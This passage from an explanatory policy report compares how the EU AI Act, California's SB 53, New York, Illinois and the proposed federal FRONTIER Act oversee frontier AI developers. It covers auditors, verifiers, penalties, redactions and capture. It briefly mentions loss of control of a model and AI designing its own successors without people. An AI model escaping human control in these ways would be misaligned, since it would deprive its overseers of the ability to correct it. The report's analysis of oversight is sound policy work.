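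Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce its requests for information with penalties. It can demand a developer's documentation, including test results. If the documentation isn't enough, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the office incorrect or misleading information. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

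The AI Office could therefore ask Larch for the consultancy's full report without waiting for a whistleblower. The public might still never see the finding that Larch left out, because signatories send the office a detailed report on each model but publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. In this respect, a European regulator may learn much more than a Californian one, while the public may learn less.

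### Proposals for stronger checks

The most developed federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with their own frameworks, as in Illinois. For the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate, so Larch could no longer pass just by keeping a weak promise.

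The bill's standard of adequacy is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would be hard to apply, since a verifier who expected great medical benefits could accept a much higher risk than one who didn't. But verifiers would have a reason to be careful, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out.

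The FRONTIER Act would also count any theft of a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would be much more likely to qualify under this definition than under SB 53. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

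Some developers also want stricter laws. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Dario Amodei's view that transparency laws were not enough and that the release of models that fail high safety standards should be blocked or reversed. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles as an early outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, whereas METR now depends on an invitation from Anthropic. The law would also govern the pace of frontier development and set limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people.

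Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A law would partly address this objection because Anthropic could not change the rules alone, but the company would still benefit if legislators copied practices it already follows.

An industry standards body has also been under discussion since a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Such a body could matter even without powers of its own, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". But if the companies wrote those practices alone, they would be setting the standard for their own reports.

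California's government wants the state to set that standard. In November, a report written with expert advice proposed baseline rules for all AI companies, independent testing from training to deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These recommendations are not law. A bill called the Assure Act would place outside auditors in major AI companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

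### Cost, expertise, capture and leaks

Industry critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, one sponsor replies that the bill covers only a handful of companies. Audit fees would be small for the largest of them. If 20 assessors worked on one company all year at $500,000 each, the total would be $10 million, about 0.3% of the yearly AI spending of a company that had just met the $10 billion threshold. Delaying a release could cost far more, but an annual audit doesn't have to cause a delay.

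The shortage of evaluators is a more serious objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals, argues that measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessor institutions mostly don't exist yet. One reply is that few people will train as auditors until a law guarantees them work, and that Illinois has allowed time for that training by starting its audits in 2028. But California's criteria for verifiers are due the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so companies can't count on having them when they choose their first auditors for Illinois.

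The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent capture mainly by licensing auditors and banning auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards in law because verifiers can adapt as models change. But companies would still pay their auditors, who might hope for another contract. The Commerce Department would issue the licences, and its testing centre has already stopped publishing under political direction. California's SB 813 faces a similar problem because its working groups must include engineers from AI companies as well as safety experts. Publishing findings would help outsiders notice if companies or officials had gained too much influence.

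SB 53 deals fairly well with the concern that publication could leak secrets. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the published and full versions later. Adding auditors would also give more people access to secrets, though they could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

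### The legal duties compared

The FRONTIER Act is included for comparison, although it is only a bill.

| Jurisdiction and status | What the company reports about itself | What an outsider must see or check | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, in force | Framework, risk assessments, internal-use summaries and incidents | A state office receives incident reports and internal-use summaries; no outside evaluation is required | Frameworks and transparency reports with redactions; yearly incident summaries from 2027 |
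| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework, risk assessments and incidents | A state office receives incident reports and can enforce the law | Frameworks and transparency reports like California's |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Safety practices and incidents; framework from 2028 | From 2028, an independent auditor checks compliance every year | The company's safety practices and framework |
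| EU, AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Tests, risk assessments and serious incidents | The AI Office can demand documents and test models; under the code, independent evaluators also test them, with two exceptions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| United States, FRONTIER Act, proposed | Framework, risk assessments and incidents | An auditor checks compliance; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges adequacy | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions |
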